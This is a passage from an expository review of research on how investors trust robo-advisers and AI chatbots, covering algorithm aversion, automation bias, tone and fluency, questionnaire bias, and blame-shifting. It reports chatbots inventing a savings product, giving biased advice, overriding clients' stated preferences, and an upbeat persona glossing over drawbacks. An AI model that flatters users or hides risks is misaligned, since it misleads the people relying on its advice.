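| Investors entirely in cash in week 10 | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Share of money in the inferior asset, weeks 7 to 10 | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Portfolios adjusted in the right direction | 19% | 40% | 90% |
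| Portfolios that spread risk correctly | 22% | 48% | 95% |
| Average loss from poor choices, out of £50 | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |

"Cash" here means a safe asset that lost 10% of its value every week. The inferior asset, which appeared in week 7, looked attractive but was worse in every outcome than a mix of the other assets. It turned £100 into £120 in two of three equally likely outcomes and into £36 in the third. Putting 40% in cash and 30% in each of the two other risky assets would have produced £123 and £42 respectively. One participant emailed the researchers to say that the inferior asset was clearly the most attractive choice and that the algorithm would have to be overruled.

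The last row of the table uses certainty equivalents, the guaranteed sums that investors would value as much as their risky portfolios, given their tolerance for risk. By this measure, advice alone saved investors £4.63, and automatic implementation saved them £7.45. The algorithm's advice was optimal by design, so these figures measure the value of good advice, and commercial robo-advisers may offer less. The extra benefit of automatic implementation came from investors who did nothing, and such investors would presumably leave a bad default in place just as readily.

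Even so, investors with automatic implementation made about a third of their visits to the platform to change what the algorithm had done. They also strayed further from its advice after a week in which every asset had lost money, although no algorithm could have predicted the random outcomes.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, similarly found that 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions followed AI advice only in part. Participants first divided a hypothetical pension balance among 11 products, with a bonus for good performance. They then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation and could revise their choices. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. Nearly a fifth of participants changed nothing, and those who revised usually moved about halfway towards the advice.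 Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference. People respond to human advice in much the same way, moving towards it but giving too much weight to their own first opinion. The experiment did not test algorithm aversion, though, because it had no human adviser for comparison.

### Why the results differ

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes two reasons for favouring humans. People may believe that humans are better at the task, or they may dislike relying on an algorithm even when it is equally good. With fees added, the choice between two advisers follows a simple rule. An investor chooses the algorithm when

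r_A − f_A − c > r_H − f_H

Here r_A and r_H are the returns the investor expects from the algorithm and the human, f_A and f_H are their fees, and c is the return the investor would give up to avoid the algorithm. Someone who enjoys using algorithms has a negative c.

Mannheim's students saw the fees and, after each round, the returns, so they had less need to rely on general impressions of humans and algorithms. Packin's respondents saw neither and had only those impressions to rely on. In one experiment, Niszczota and Kaszás described the two advisers as about equally accurate, so the preference for humans looks like a dislike of algorithms. But the researchers also mentioned that accuracy might differ between industries, and participants who chose the humans often cited human knowledge and experience, so beliefs about performance probably still played a part.

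Antoniou's own experiment found no sign of either motive. Participants learned whether human economists or AI chatbots had written the answers to five economic questions, then judged whether the answers were correct. They did not systematically favour the human answers, though judging an answer requires less trust than handing over savings.

The alternative to the algorithm probably explains more of the disagreement than any other factor. People are reluctant to give up their own judgement. For example, the students studied by Filiz and colleagues made 60% of the decisions themselves. When people choose between an algorithm and another person, they tend to choose each about half the time. Lambrecht and colleagues cite an experiment by Holzmeister and colleagues in which investors were more inclined to delegate to an algorithm than to a human.

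Dietvorst's participants lost faith in an algorithm after seeing it err, but the Mannheim students ended up slightly favouring the algorithm in their study. The students also saw the human manager make mistakes, and they could not choose to invest for themselves. An algorithm's errors seem to reduce trust less when people can see that the alternative is imperfect too.

The morality of an investment affects whether people think a computer should have authority over a portfolio, but the evidence that it affects their choice of adviser is weak. When money depended on the choice, 47.8% of Niszczota and Kaszás's participants chose the algorithm for controversial stocks and 56.5% for ordinary ones. In their other choice experiment, the type of stock made no difference. In one of the experiments on authority, aversion to algorithms was larger for ordinary companies, which the moral explanation does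 not predict.

Payment makes people think about performance but doesn't eliminate overconfidence. Niszczota and Kaszás found the strongest aversion to algorithms in hypothetical questions and none overall when participants could earn a bonus for choosing well. Filiz and colleagues also paid for good decisions, but their students still turned down an algorithmic adviser that could not be beaten.

**Stated and actual choices.** The Mannheim researchers also analysed a 2019 survey of 2,061 German adults. Only 29% had heard of investment algorithms. Of those, 48% would have given a hypothetical €20,000 to an algorithm rather than a human fund manager, but only 7% said they used a robo-adviser, and 37% used an adviser at a bank. Distrust could explain this gap, but so could habit, since many older investors chose their advisers before robo-advisers existed.

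The dislike that c measures may come partly from betrayal aversion, a stronger dislike of harm when it is caused by a person or product meant to protect us. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff described it in 2003. Most people in their experiments preferred a less safe airbag to a safer one that had a tiny chance of killing them. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser found that people want better odds to take a risk that depends on another person's trustworthiness than to take the same risk when it depends only on chance.

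*Till Tech Do Us Part*, a paper in the journal *Management Science*, examines the role of betrayal aversion in the use of algorithms. In investing, betrayal aversion would explain why a client might accept a 10% loss from a falling market but not from a system that was supposed to protect the client's savings. Its effect on the choice between human advisers and algorithms is less clear. A person can break a promise deliberately, which may feel like a worse betrayal than a software failure, so betrayal aversion could also push clients towards the algorithm. Packin's respondents and the Mannheim students did not turn against the algorithm after losses, but neither study measured betrayal aversion directly. An experiment to isolate it would have to keep the odds of losing the same and vary only whether the loss came from the market or from the adviser.

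### Does a preference for algorithms show automation bias?

Packin argues that people have more confidence in algorithms than in human experts and keep it after an algorithm fails, so they must see algorithms as a superior authority. As a result, Packin argues, they stop seeking second opinions and follow mistakes that a second opinion would have caught. Packin calls this "the death of the second opinion".

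The survey supports the claim about confidence, at least for hypothetical advice and people who take online surveys. Experiments with real payments suggest the preference is weaker when people have to choose.

Loyalty after a loss is harder to interpret. Packin treats the 30% fall as evidence that the adviser's recommendation was wrong, but a sound recommendation can lose money too. Suppose a diversified portfolio of shares has an expected return of 7% a year and a standard deviation of 18%. If returns follow a bell curve, the portfolio loses 30% or more in about 2% of years. A reckless portfolio with the same expected return and a standard deviation of 40% loses that much in about 18% of years.

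A fall of 30% in one year should therefore make an investor much more suspicious. An investor who was 60% sure that the automated adviser was sound should now be only 14% sure, and one who was 50% sure of the stockbroker should be only 10% sure. The investor with the automated adviser should still be the more trusting of the two, so the pattern Packin found is what one would expect from reasonable people who started with more confidence in the algorithm.

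These people may simply expect an automated adviser to be cheaper and competent enough, without regarding algorithms as a superior authority. Lambrecht and colleagues cite research showing that human advisers often share their clients' biases. By the rule above, even an investor who dislikes algorithms should choose one if the savings in fees outweigh the dislike. The survey did not mention fees, so it cannot show how many respondents reasoned this way, but it does not rule this explanation out.

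The inference about second opinions has the least support, because the survey had no questions about them. Packin's example from consumer finance is a study of American homebuyers, many of whom did not compare mortgage lenders, which cost them an average of about $300 a year. The study shows that people often skip second opinions, but not that algorithms are the reason. Skipping a second opinion can also be sensible if getting one costs money and is unlikely to change the decision. In the Korean pension experiment, participants who had already made their own choice kept much of it, which gives some reason to doubt that people simply defer to AI.

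Finally, automation bias requires an error that the person could have caught. In Packin's example from outside finance, the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, after the ship's computer system recorded it as a fighter jet, even though other evidence suggested that it was a civilian plane. The survey's respondents never saw the recommendation or any evidence against it, so they had no chance to catch an error.

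## Can investors tell good automated advice from bad?

To test over-trust directly, an experiment has to show people both good and bad advice and grade it by something other than short-term returns, which are mostly luck. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) graded advice by how well each stock suited the client. Their participants barely noticed the difference between better and worse advisers. But the study was small, and larger experiments suggest that investors notice some faults and miss others.

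### Better and worse advisers side by side

The researchers recruited 64 people at a university, all interested in investing, and had usable data from 60. Each participant played an investor from a short story. One investor liked fast-growing healthcare companies, another wanted steady dividends, and a third took risks on undervalued companies. Every story implied three investment preferences without listing them. A financial expert set the correct ranking of four stocks by scoring each on how many of the three preferences it met.

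A chatbot first interviewed the participant about these preferences, usually for about five minutes. The participant then discussed the four stocks with it, one at a time, and ranked them. Everyone did this with two versions of the chatbot and rated both. All versions ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and had the same prices and company information.

One group compared a plain adviser with a personalised one. Both interviewed the client, but only the personalised adviser had the client's answers when it discussed the stocks. The other group compared two personalised advisers, one instructed to be outgoing and agreeable (extroverted) and the other to be careful and reserved (conscientious).

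The measure of success was Spearman's rank correlation between the client's ranking and the expert's:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of stocks, and d is the difference between a stock's place in one ranking and its place in the other. With four stocks and no ties, the formula simplifies to 1 − Σd²/10. Identical rankings score 1, a complete reversal scores −1, and random guesses average 0. A client who puts the best stock third but ranks the others in the right order scores 0.4.

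| Adviser | Agreement with the expert, all clients | Preferences captured | Preferences not captured | Willingness to use the adviser (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.11 | n/a | n/a | 5.3 |
| Personalised | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 | 5.5 |
| Personalised, extroverted | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 | 5.5 |
| Personalised, conscientious | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 | 4.9 |

An interview counted as successful if it captured more than half of the client's preferences. The personalised adviser's clients agreed with the expert far more than the plain adviser's clients did after a successful interview, but did worse than guessing after a failed one.

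Yet clients rated the plain and personalised advisers about equally on six of seven questions, including both about trust. The exception was whether the adviser provided the necessary financial knowledge, where the personalised one scored higher. The problem is clearest in the ratings for "The advisor understands my needs." The plain adviser, which had none of the client's answers, averaged 5.76 out of 7, and the personalised one averaged 5.72.

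The second group was more willing to use the extroverted adviser than the conscientious one, although the extroverted adviser's clients produced rankings further from the expert's. Clients whose interviews with both advisers had succeeded also felt more emotional trust in the extroverted one.

The participants were playing a part, and someone who misread the story would have given wrong answers in the interview and then ranked the stocks by the same misreading. This would have produced a failed interview and a poor ranking even if the chatbot had no influence. The researchers did find participants who confused growth stocks with value stocks, as well as cases in which the chatbot overrode what the client had said. The figure of −0.23 is therefore weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the chatbot steered people to the wrong stocks. It also rests on very few people, since the reported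 averages imply that only about seven of 29 interviews failed.

The comparison of personas is also uncertain. The score of a random ranking of four stocks has a standard deviation of 1/√3, or about 0.58, so the average over 31 people has a standard error of about 0.10. If each person's two rankings were unrelated, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.15. The gap between the conscientious and extroverted advisers was 0.14, which could easily be chance. The preference for the extroverted adviser is better supported than the claim that its guidance was worse.

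No participants ranked the stocks without an adviser, so the study cannot separate automation bias from ignorance. A newer, larger model would probably conduct better interviews, but that would not make its clients better at noticing when one had gone wrong.

### Persona and fluency

The two personas suggest how tone can mislead. The extroverted adviser used more positive words and fewer negative or uncertain ones. It tended to dwell on a stock's strengths and pass over serious drawbacks, so clients had less information for telling suitable stocks from unsuitable ones. Its cheerfulness also made it seem competent. Seven of the 31 participants described it as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the conscientious adviser as analytical but less confident. The conscientious adviser's doubts were useful information about the stocks, but some clients seem to have seen them as a weakness in the adviser.

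Fluency, the ease with which a text reads, can mislead in a similar way. Readers who cannot judge whether advice is right can still judge whether it is clear and well organised, and may rely on that instead.

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, varied the style of financial advice while keeping the facts and recommendations the same. They wrote eight scenarios about decisions such as paying off a credit card or holding too much of one stock. GPT-5.3 Instant answered each in a neutral, analytical style. The researchers then rewrote each answer twice, once in the measured voice of a financial planner and once in the chatty voice of an online forum. Each of 285 American adults rated four pieces of advice.

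Participants rated the planner's style about a third of a standard deviation higher than the AI style for clarity, reasoning and fit. They also thought it less likely to mislead or cause financial harm, but no better at acknowledging risks. When they saw all three versions of one answer side by side, 47% ranked the planner's style first, 29% the forum's and 24% the AI's. The planner's style did equally well when the advice had no label showing its source.

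All of the advice in this experiment was sound, so no participant accepted an error. The planner's style also spelled out trade-offs, which a reader can reasonably value. Style, labels, the type of decision and the participant's familiarity with it together explained only 10% to 15% of the variation in rated quality, trust and intention to follow the advice. Participants also worried more about harm when the stakes were high. But a language model can imitate a planner's style whether or not its recommendation is good, so the style is weak evidence of the advice's quality.

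### Borrowed authority and assumed objectivity

Clients who cannot assess an adviser themselves may trust one that has a job title, a certificate or a human colleague. They may take these as signs that a competent person checked the advice, but perhaps nobody did, or the check covered something else.

Kapadia and colleagues tested this by showing some participants correct labels, some wrong labels and some no labels. Participants rated a source with an expert label 0.23 standard deviations more knowledgeable than one with no label. The researchers found no sign that this effect depended on the style of the text beneath the label. Yet only 7% of participants said that the source had influenced their ranking. Some may have been unaware of the influence, although people's accounts of their own reasons are poor evidence either way.

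The Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) describes a Canadian experiment in which people received investment suggestions from a human, an AI tool or a human using an AI tool. People followed suggestions from the human using an AI tool most closely, and their portfolios deviated 9% less from these than from the suggestions of a human alone. The Ontario Securities Commission cautions that some of the findings were not statistically significant and may be due to chance.

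Certificates have had less effect than one might expect. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it to give an adviser. One group had a human adviser, and three had FinBot, the robo-adviser from the previous section. Of those three, one learned nothing about FinBot's quality, one read that TÜV, an inspection body best known for checking cars, had certified it, and one read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that it worked correctly. Such a proof covers every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only a sample. It could show, for example, that FinBot never gives a risk-averse client a high-risk portfolio, whatever else the client answers.

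Neither the certificate nor the proof increased trust, which averaged 3.16 out of 5 without either, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. The average investment was about €51,700 without either, €54,500 with the certificate and €56,000 with the proof, but these differences could be due to chance. The proof did make people feel they understood FinBot better, though the study barely explained what the proof involved. The three FinBot groups invested about €54,000 on average, compared with almost €60,000 for the human adviser. This gap was statistically significant in one of the paper's tests, although the paper's discussion plays down any preference for the human.

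The participants then learned that after five years the adviser had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year. This mattered far more than any assurance. People rated the successful adviser's dependability at 4.9 out of 7 and the unsuccessful one's at 3.4. Their reaction was partly reasonable, because the researchers had told them that the investment strategy itself had succeeded or failed, but it was also partly outcome bias, because they had been told that market conditions were partly responsible. Five years of returns are weak evidence of whether FinBot respects a client's risk preferences, which is what the proof was about.

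People may also trust a machine because they assume it is objective. It earns no commission, has no emotions and seems to have read everything, so checking it can feel unnecessary. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* offers some evidence from outside finance, a 2024 experiment in which participants judged whether game show contestants were lying, with help from AI advisers of varying quality. Those who relied on a poor adviser without knowing its accuracy did worse than they would have alone, partly because they expected too much of AI. Their performance recovered once they learned how accurate it was. Information about accuracy may help more than a certificate because it shows people how often to expect a mistake.

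The evidence for this mechanism in finance is weaker. In Kapadia and colleagues' experiment, labelling advice as AI-generated did not significantly change how people rated it.

Investors who assume that automated advice is objective are also often wrong. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed language models irrelevant images before asking them to choose between a safe and a risky asset. Cheerful images made the models choose the risky asset 16.8 percentage points more often, but hardly changed their estimates of how likely that asset was to be good. A client who asked such a model for its reasoning might see sensible probabilities next to a recommendation that did not follow from them.

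### Questionnaires that look like measurements

The risk questionnaire also makes robo-advisers seem objective. The client answers questions, and the software adds up points to produce a score that looks like a measurement of the client's risk tolerance, but the score depends on how the firm designed the questions.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market*, tested whether the order of the answers affects which one investors choose. They surveyed 3,146 members of an American investors' association, most of whom were over 60 and had invested for more than 20 years. One question asked how large a loss on $100,000 they could tolerate in a year. When the biggest loss, 40%, was at the bottom of the list, 28% chose it. When it was at the top, 39% did. A question about investment horizon showed a similar effect, but questions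 about facts such as age and sex did not. People who are unsure probably start from the first option they read and do not move far enough from it.

The researchers then ran a field trial with a Chinese robo-adviser, in which 7,141 clients answered its 11-question survey. Half saw the most cautious answers first and half saw the riskiest first. Listing the riskiest first raised the average risk score by 3.35 points on a scale from 18 to 89, and raised the share of clients in the highest of five risk categories from 48% to 57%.

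The bias then passes into the advice. The software turns answers into points, points into a score and the score into a category. A client in the top category reads, "Your risk profile is Aggressive", and the firm sells a strategy with the same name, which holds 47% in shares compared with 24% for its Stable strategy. According to Yan and colleagues, clients in the lowest category cannot invest in stocks, and changing the order of the answers reduced the share of clients in that category from 4.5% to 2.2%. The arithmetic is correct at each step, so a client who checked it would find nothing wrong.

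However, clients who saw the riskiest answers first were less likely to invest. During the trial, 23.2% of them bought one of the robo-adviser's strategies, compared with 25.7% of the others. The researchers suggest that the software steered some clients towards strategies that felt too risky, so they did not invest at all. Among clients who did buy, those in the riskiest-first group put an average of RMB3,280 more into the Aggressive strategy, and the average purchase was RMB27,840. This difference is only just statistically significant, and the comparison is imperfect because the order of the answers had already affected who bought.

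Some clients seem to have sensed that the advice did not suit them, though they could not have known why. Chinese clients had to approve each transaction, so they could refuse. Yan and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger in the United States, where robo-advisers usually carry out the plan without asking again. Neither the survey nor the trial compared this with advice from a person, and a human adviser who used the same form would presumably have the same bias.

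### How good chatbots' advice is

Investors trust a chatbot too much only if they trust it more than the quality of its advice warrants, and in 2026 that quality depended heavily on the question.

Chatbots do well on the basics of saving. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 Americans to write their own requests for help with spending, saving and investing. They sent versions of these requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated the results of following its advice year after year. The advice was closer than the respondents' actual behaviour to life cycle theory, the standard economic account of how to spread spending and risk over a lifetime. Almost everyone who followed it would have more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. They would hold mostly diversified share funds, with the proportion falling as they aged past 45. Results for Gemini 3 Flash and the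 more recent GPT-5.6 Terra were similar.

This looks better than the result in the working paper described earlier, in which models recommended concentrated portfolios of much-publicised companies. The difference may be partly because those models were asked for a general investment strategy, whereas these respondents described their own finances.

The advice had subtler flaws. GPT-5.2 relied on round numbers and rules of thumb, and recommended sharp spending cuts after a job loss even when the person had enough savings to avoid them. It also varied its advice between people for poor reasons. For example, it recommended larger shareholdings to men than to women. About two thirds of this gap came from differences in what men and women wrote, and the rest arose because the model responded differently to identical requests when only the gender changed. Wealth at 60 differed by 4% to 6% between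 groups defined by gender, financial literacy or experience with AI.

A user cannot easily detect such flaws, because each person sees only one answer. In the Korean pension experiment by Choi and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o produced an aggressive and a conservative recommendation from the same information about the pension products. Of the participants who changed their choices, 95% moved towards whichever recommendation they had seen. This altered how much risk they took but did not detectably improve their return for that risk. Newer models also disagree with one another. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), which gave the same 1,000 investor profiles to GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, is subtitled "Same Client, Different Advice".

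Automated advice can be too cautious. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of the models in its study recommended more cautious portfolios than professional advisers did, with little reduction in long-term volatility. The extra caution could leave someone investing £100,000 as much as £42,000 poorer after 20 years. However, the professionals' fees erased much of their advantage, so a client who chose a chatbot over an adviser might lose little.

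Chatbots are less reliable on facts that change. In 2026 the British consumer organisation Which? put 15 common money questions to the free versions of five AI tools and scored their accuracy between 58% and 67%. ChatGPT invented a savings product, and two tools quoted capital gains tax rates out of date since October 2024. Google objected that 15 questions are too few to be representative, and OpenAI said its own tests with web search turned on gave different results.

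All five tools scored higher for clarity than for accuracy, by 2 to 10 points. Readers can judge clarity for themselves, so this gap would probably lead them to trust the tools too much. *Can you trust AI?*, by Laughlin, describes an earlier test by the same organisation that shows how this can happen. A researcher asked ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free British savings account. The allowance is £20,000. ChatGPT missed the mistake and answered confidently, and a user who did not know the limit would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

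Forecasting is the weakest area. In *Can Generative AI Truly Democratize Investment Analysis?*, Pan, Cui and Yang (2026) recorded stock predictions from Gemini Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, and later compared them with actual results. Its predictions of whether prices would rise or fall were no better than chance over any period. They mostly followed the sentiment of its sources, which did not predict returns. Professional research is hard for AI too. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1, with a publicly available set of tools, scored 55.9% on *FrontierFinance*, a 2026 benchmark that grades long answers to investment-research tasks against experts' criteria. But few retail investors need research of that kind.

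The quality of the advice also depends on the user. Choukhmane and colleagues got better advice on smoothing spending when they wrote a structured request with full details of the person's finances. In a more typical example from MIT Sloan, a user asks where to invest $50 and then $25 a month. Finance experts interviewed for Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) thought chatbots work best for very basic questions and for users who supply a lot of data, but make mistakes on questions in between. Many people ask these in-between questions, and often leave out a detail because they do not know it matters.

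A beginner who buys a cheap diversified fund on a chatbot's advice is relying on it for something it does well, but would be trusting it too much by acting on its share tips or on a tax rate that nobody has checked. All of these answers are likely to be equally well written, so the beginner has to judge how far to trust each one by the type of question.

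## Delegating in order to avoid blaming oneself

People can follow automated advice without thinking highly of it. Investors who let somebody else pick a stock can blame that person instead of themselves if it loses money. If people delegate partly to avoid blaming themselves, they may rely on a system more than its quality justifies. They also have a reason not to check its recommendations, because anyone who reviews and approves a bad recommendation shares responsibility for it.

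### Why investors keep losing stocks and sell losing funds

The theory began as an explanation of the disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell winners more readily than losers. According to *Disposition effect* (2018), an overview of the research, this habit makes investors pay more capital gains tax than they need to, since someone who must raise cash can usually reduce the tax by selling a loser. In *What drives the disposition effect?*, Zuchel argued that the usual explanations, such as mistaken forecasts and changing attitudes to risk, did not fit the evidence, and instead proposed cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs or choices contradict each other.

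Chang, Solomon and Westerfield (2013) developed and tested this idea in *Looking for Someone to Blame*, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2016. Suppose an investor buys a stock, believing it is a good decision, and then the price falls. People resist admitting such mistakes. It is easier for the investor to decide that the fall is bad luck and will reverse, and to keep the stock, because selling would mean admitting the mistake.

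Investors who lose money in a fund can avoid blaming themselves by blaming the manager who chose its investments. Selling the fund then punishes the manager and spares the investors from having to justify staying with a bad one. The theory therefore predicts a disposition effect for stocks that people pick themselves and the opposite for funds managed by someone else.

Chang and colleagues checked this against the records of almost 129,000 accounts at a large discount brokerage from 1991 to 1996. They looked only at months in which an investor sold something, because in other months they could not tell whether the investor had decided to hold or had not looked. Their estimates imply the following chances that an investor sold a given holding in one of those months.

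| Investors | Losing stock | Winning stock | Losing fund | Winning fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21.7% | 25.6% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| Holding stocks and funds in the same month | 18.9% | 20.5% | 23.2% | 18.4% |

Across all investors, people sold winning stocks and winning funds about equally often. The difference was in how often they sold losing ones, as the theory predicts, since investors don't need to explain away a gain. The pattern also holds among people who owned both stocks and funds, so it cannot come entirely from cautious people buying funds and bold people buying stocks. It is weaker in that group, though, so differences between investors probably explain some of it.

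The pattern extends beyond stocks and share funds. The brokerage sorted its customers' holdings into 24 asset classes. In all four classes with a clear disposition effect, investors choose the assets themselves. Five of the seven classes with a clear reverse effect had a manager. Index funds resemble other funds in most respects, but their managers only copy an index and so are hard to blame for losses. Investors were about equally likely to sell index funds at a gain or at a loss.

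### The trading game

Account records do not show what investors felt, so the researchers also ran a trading game with 520 undergraduates at the University of Southern California. For 12 weeks in 2012, each student managed an imaginary $100,000 at real market prices. Half the game's marks, or 5% of the course grade, depended on returns. Some students traded the 30 large companies in the Dow Jones index, and others traded 30 actively managed funds. All students had to type a reason for each trade.

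The researchers then changed the website for randomly chosen students. One version reminded students of their own reasons for buying an asset whenever they viewed their portfolio or went to sell, which should make a loss more uncomfortable. Another version, shown only to students who traded funds, replaced "buy" and "sell" with "hire" and "fire", attributed gains and losses to the fund manager, and linked to the manager's biography.

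Students were 3.5 percentage points less likely to sell a winning stock than a losing one without the reminder, and 12.2 points more likely with it. The same reminder had the opposite effect on fund traders. Those who did not see their reasons were 4.8 points less likely to sell a winning fund than a losing one, and those who did were 25.9 points less likely. The "hire" and "fire" wording had a similar effect, widening the gap from 5.9 points to 27.0.

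The reminder had opposite effects on students' trading in stocks and in funds, which is hard to explain without something like blame. If it had only made students more careful or more averse to losses, it should have changed both kinds of trading in the same way.

The best rival explanation is that poor returns may reveal a poor manager, whom a sensible client would leave. But the students had years of past returns to consult, so they should have learned little from a few bad weeks, and the reminder contained only what they had written themselves. In a closing survey, students who saw either version of the website reported learning no more about managers' skill than other students did. Among fund traders who saw their own reasons, those who had lost money reported learning less than those who had gained. This fits the theory, because people who want to protect a decision have a motive to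 dismiss evidence against it.

The experiment leaves room for doubt because nobody asked the students whom they blamed. The word "fire" may simply suggest what one does with an employee who performs badly, and the biographies did provide some new information. The estimated effects are large but imprecise, so the true effects could be much smaller.

*Cut your losses and let your profits run* (Aspara and Hoffmann, 2015) reports results that fit the theory less well. Three experiments reversed the disposition effect by shifting people's sense of personal responsibility, in one case by having them attribute past gains to outside factors and past losses to their own faults. If self-blame stops people from selling losing investments, this should have made them less willing to sell. The theory may apply only to people who are still avoiding an admission of error, since those who have already accepted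 the blame no longer need to protect themselves by holding on.

If the theory is right, people will readily hand over decisions but quickly leave the delegate after a loss, whether or not the delegate was at fault. Leaving could harm a client whose sound portfolio has had one bad year. Past fund returns are a weak guide to future ones, so dropping losing funds probably gains investors little.

### A robo-adviser that says when to sell

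A robo-adviser might also help people sell losing stocks. Back, Morana and Spann (2023), in *When do robo-advisors make us better investors?*, tested this in a laboratory experiment with 195 participants. Participants traded six assets over ten rounds, and each asset's price rose by 6% or fell by 5% in every round. Some assets had a better chance of rising than others, but participants did not know which, so the asset that had risen most was the best one to buy and holding on to losers was a mistake. Half of the participants could ask a chatbot named Charles for advice, and it always recommended buying the asset with the highest price and selling the rest.

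Participants with the adviser took 23% of their opportunities to sell at a loss, compared with 14% for the control group, but sold winners at about the same rate. Their final portfolios were worth nearly 4% more, even though 20 of the 96 never asked for advice. They still held losing assets far longer than the best strategy would have.

The improvement came from sales at a loss, which matches the brokerage data, but this is not evidence that anyone blamed Charles. Participants may have followed the advice only because it was correct. Back and colleagues offer another explanation, that a recommendation from an independent source makes people more willing to question their original purchase. Such an adviser helps investors admit a mistake, unlike a fund manager, who helps them avoid doing so.

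### Choosing an algorithm or a professional

Both of these experiments concern what people do after a loss. In *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues (2020) studied why people delegate in the first place. In early 2019, 550 members of the Swedish public each made 25 investment decisions, each time dividing 100 kronor among two or five assets whose payoffs depended on a coin toss. They learned only afterwards that they could be paid according to a delegate's decisions instead of their own. Since they had already made their own decisions, delegating could not save them any effort.

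The researchers randomly offered each person one of three delegates: an algorithm, a finance professional who would earn exactly what the client earned, or a finance professional who received 200 kronor regardless of the result. The professionals were real analysts, advisers, traders, fund managers and brokers.

The researchers also asked participants how much they trusted investment algorithms and people in finance, and how prone they were to shift blame onto others. The last two columns of the table show how much the probability of delegating rose with a one standard deviation higher score on each measure.

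| Delegate offered | Share who delegated | Effect of trust in the delegate | Effect of tendency to shift blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 37.9% | 17.4 points | 5.3 points (not significant) |
| Professional paid like the client | 25.9% | 12.1 points | 2.6 points (not significant) |
| Professional on a flat fee | 16.9% | 6.8 points | 5.7 points |
| All three groups together | 26.9% | 12.3 points | 4.5 points |

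Trust mattered almost three times as much as blame. People who had made better decisions on their own delegated less, while scores for financial literacy and numeracy made no clear difference. Those who delegated were willing to pay about the same for each type of delegate, on average between 31 and 35 kronor out of a possible 50.

The results are not evidence that people find a machine harder to blame than a person. The blame effect for the algorithm is not statistically significant on its own, but it is almost as large as the effect for professionals on a flat fee, and each group had only about 180 people. The results also don't show that blame-shifting causes delegation, because the researchers measured the tendency to shift blame with two survey questions and did not vary it.

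The algorithm's popularity also has a simpler explanation. Participants read that it would maximise their expected profit at the level of risk they chose, and nobody could promise this about a stranger. The professionals were indeed less predictable. They came close to the requested risk on average, but a quarter of the portfolios they built for the second-lowest of four risk levels were riskier than half of those for the next level up.

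### Paying someone else to call a coin toss

A survey question can only measure how people describe themselves. In *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2026) observed what people did when they had almost no reason to delegate other than to avoid blaming themselves. Their 789 participants, all UK residents, chose among lotteries for real money. In the trivial version, two lotteries paid the same two amounts on a coin toss and differed only in which amount went with heads, so no skill could improve the choice.

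Participants could choose for themselves or pay a fee to copy one of five people who had done the task earlier. About half delegated the trivial choice. In the version that hid the earlier participants' earnings, so that nobody could pick whom to copy based on past luck, 54% delegated at a fee of 10 pence and 44% at a fee of £1, which was about 15% of average earnings. Delegation was about 11 percentage points higher for a complex portfolio task, which suggests that some people also want help with hard decisions.

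A follow-up experiment with 200 of the 789 participants tested whether people delegated only to finish sooner. They had to make the choice themselves before deciding whether to delegate it, so delegating took extra effort. The delegation rate fell by only about seven percentage points, and it hardly changed among participants who had answered every comprehension question correctly on the first attempt.

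Freer and colleagues conclude by elimination that blame-shifting plays a major role, but they define it broadly to include any wish to avoid making a decision, including a wish to avoid regret. People who described themselves as prone to blaming others did delegate more often, which supports the narrower meaning of shifting blame onto someone else. However, the website showed quality ratings for the people available to copy, even for the trivial task, so some participants may have inferred that quality mattered there. Delegation also fell by about nine points between the first and third tasks, so some of it may have come from novelty or confusion.

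These results contrast with those of Filiz and colleagues, whose students usually turned down a robo-adviser. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. One possible reason is that the German students had a problem they thought they could solve, so delegating meant giving up a chance to be right. A coin toss takes no skill, so people who delegate it give up only the blame for an unlucky call.

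### Is a machine a good scapegoat?

Freer's participants copied humans. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2023), in *Managerial advice-taking*, compared a human scapegoat with a machine, though in sales forecasting rather than investing. They asked 143 managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland to predict a company's sales of walking aids for the coming year. All the managers received the same recommended figure, but some got it from a marketing expert and others from an AI. The figure was poor because the method used to produce it lagged behind a growing market.

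Managers whose forecast missed by more than 10% had to write a justification to the board. In one version of the task, they were exempt if they left the adviser's recommendation unchanged, which in effect let them blame the adviser. To improve the forecast, they had to give up this protection.

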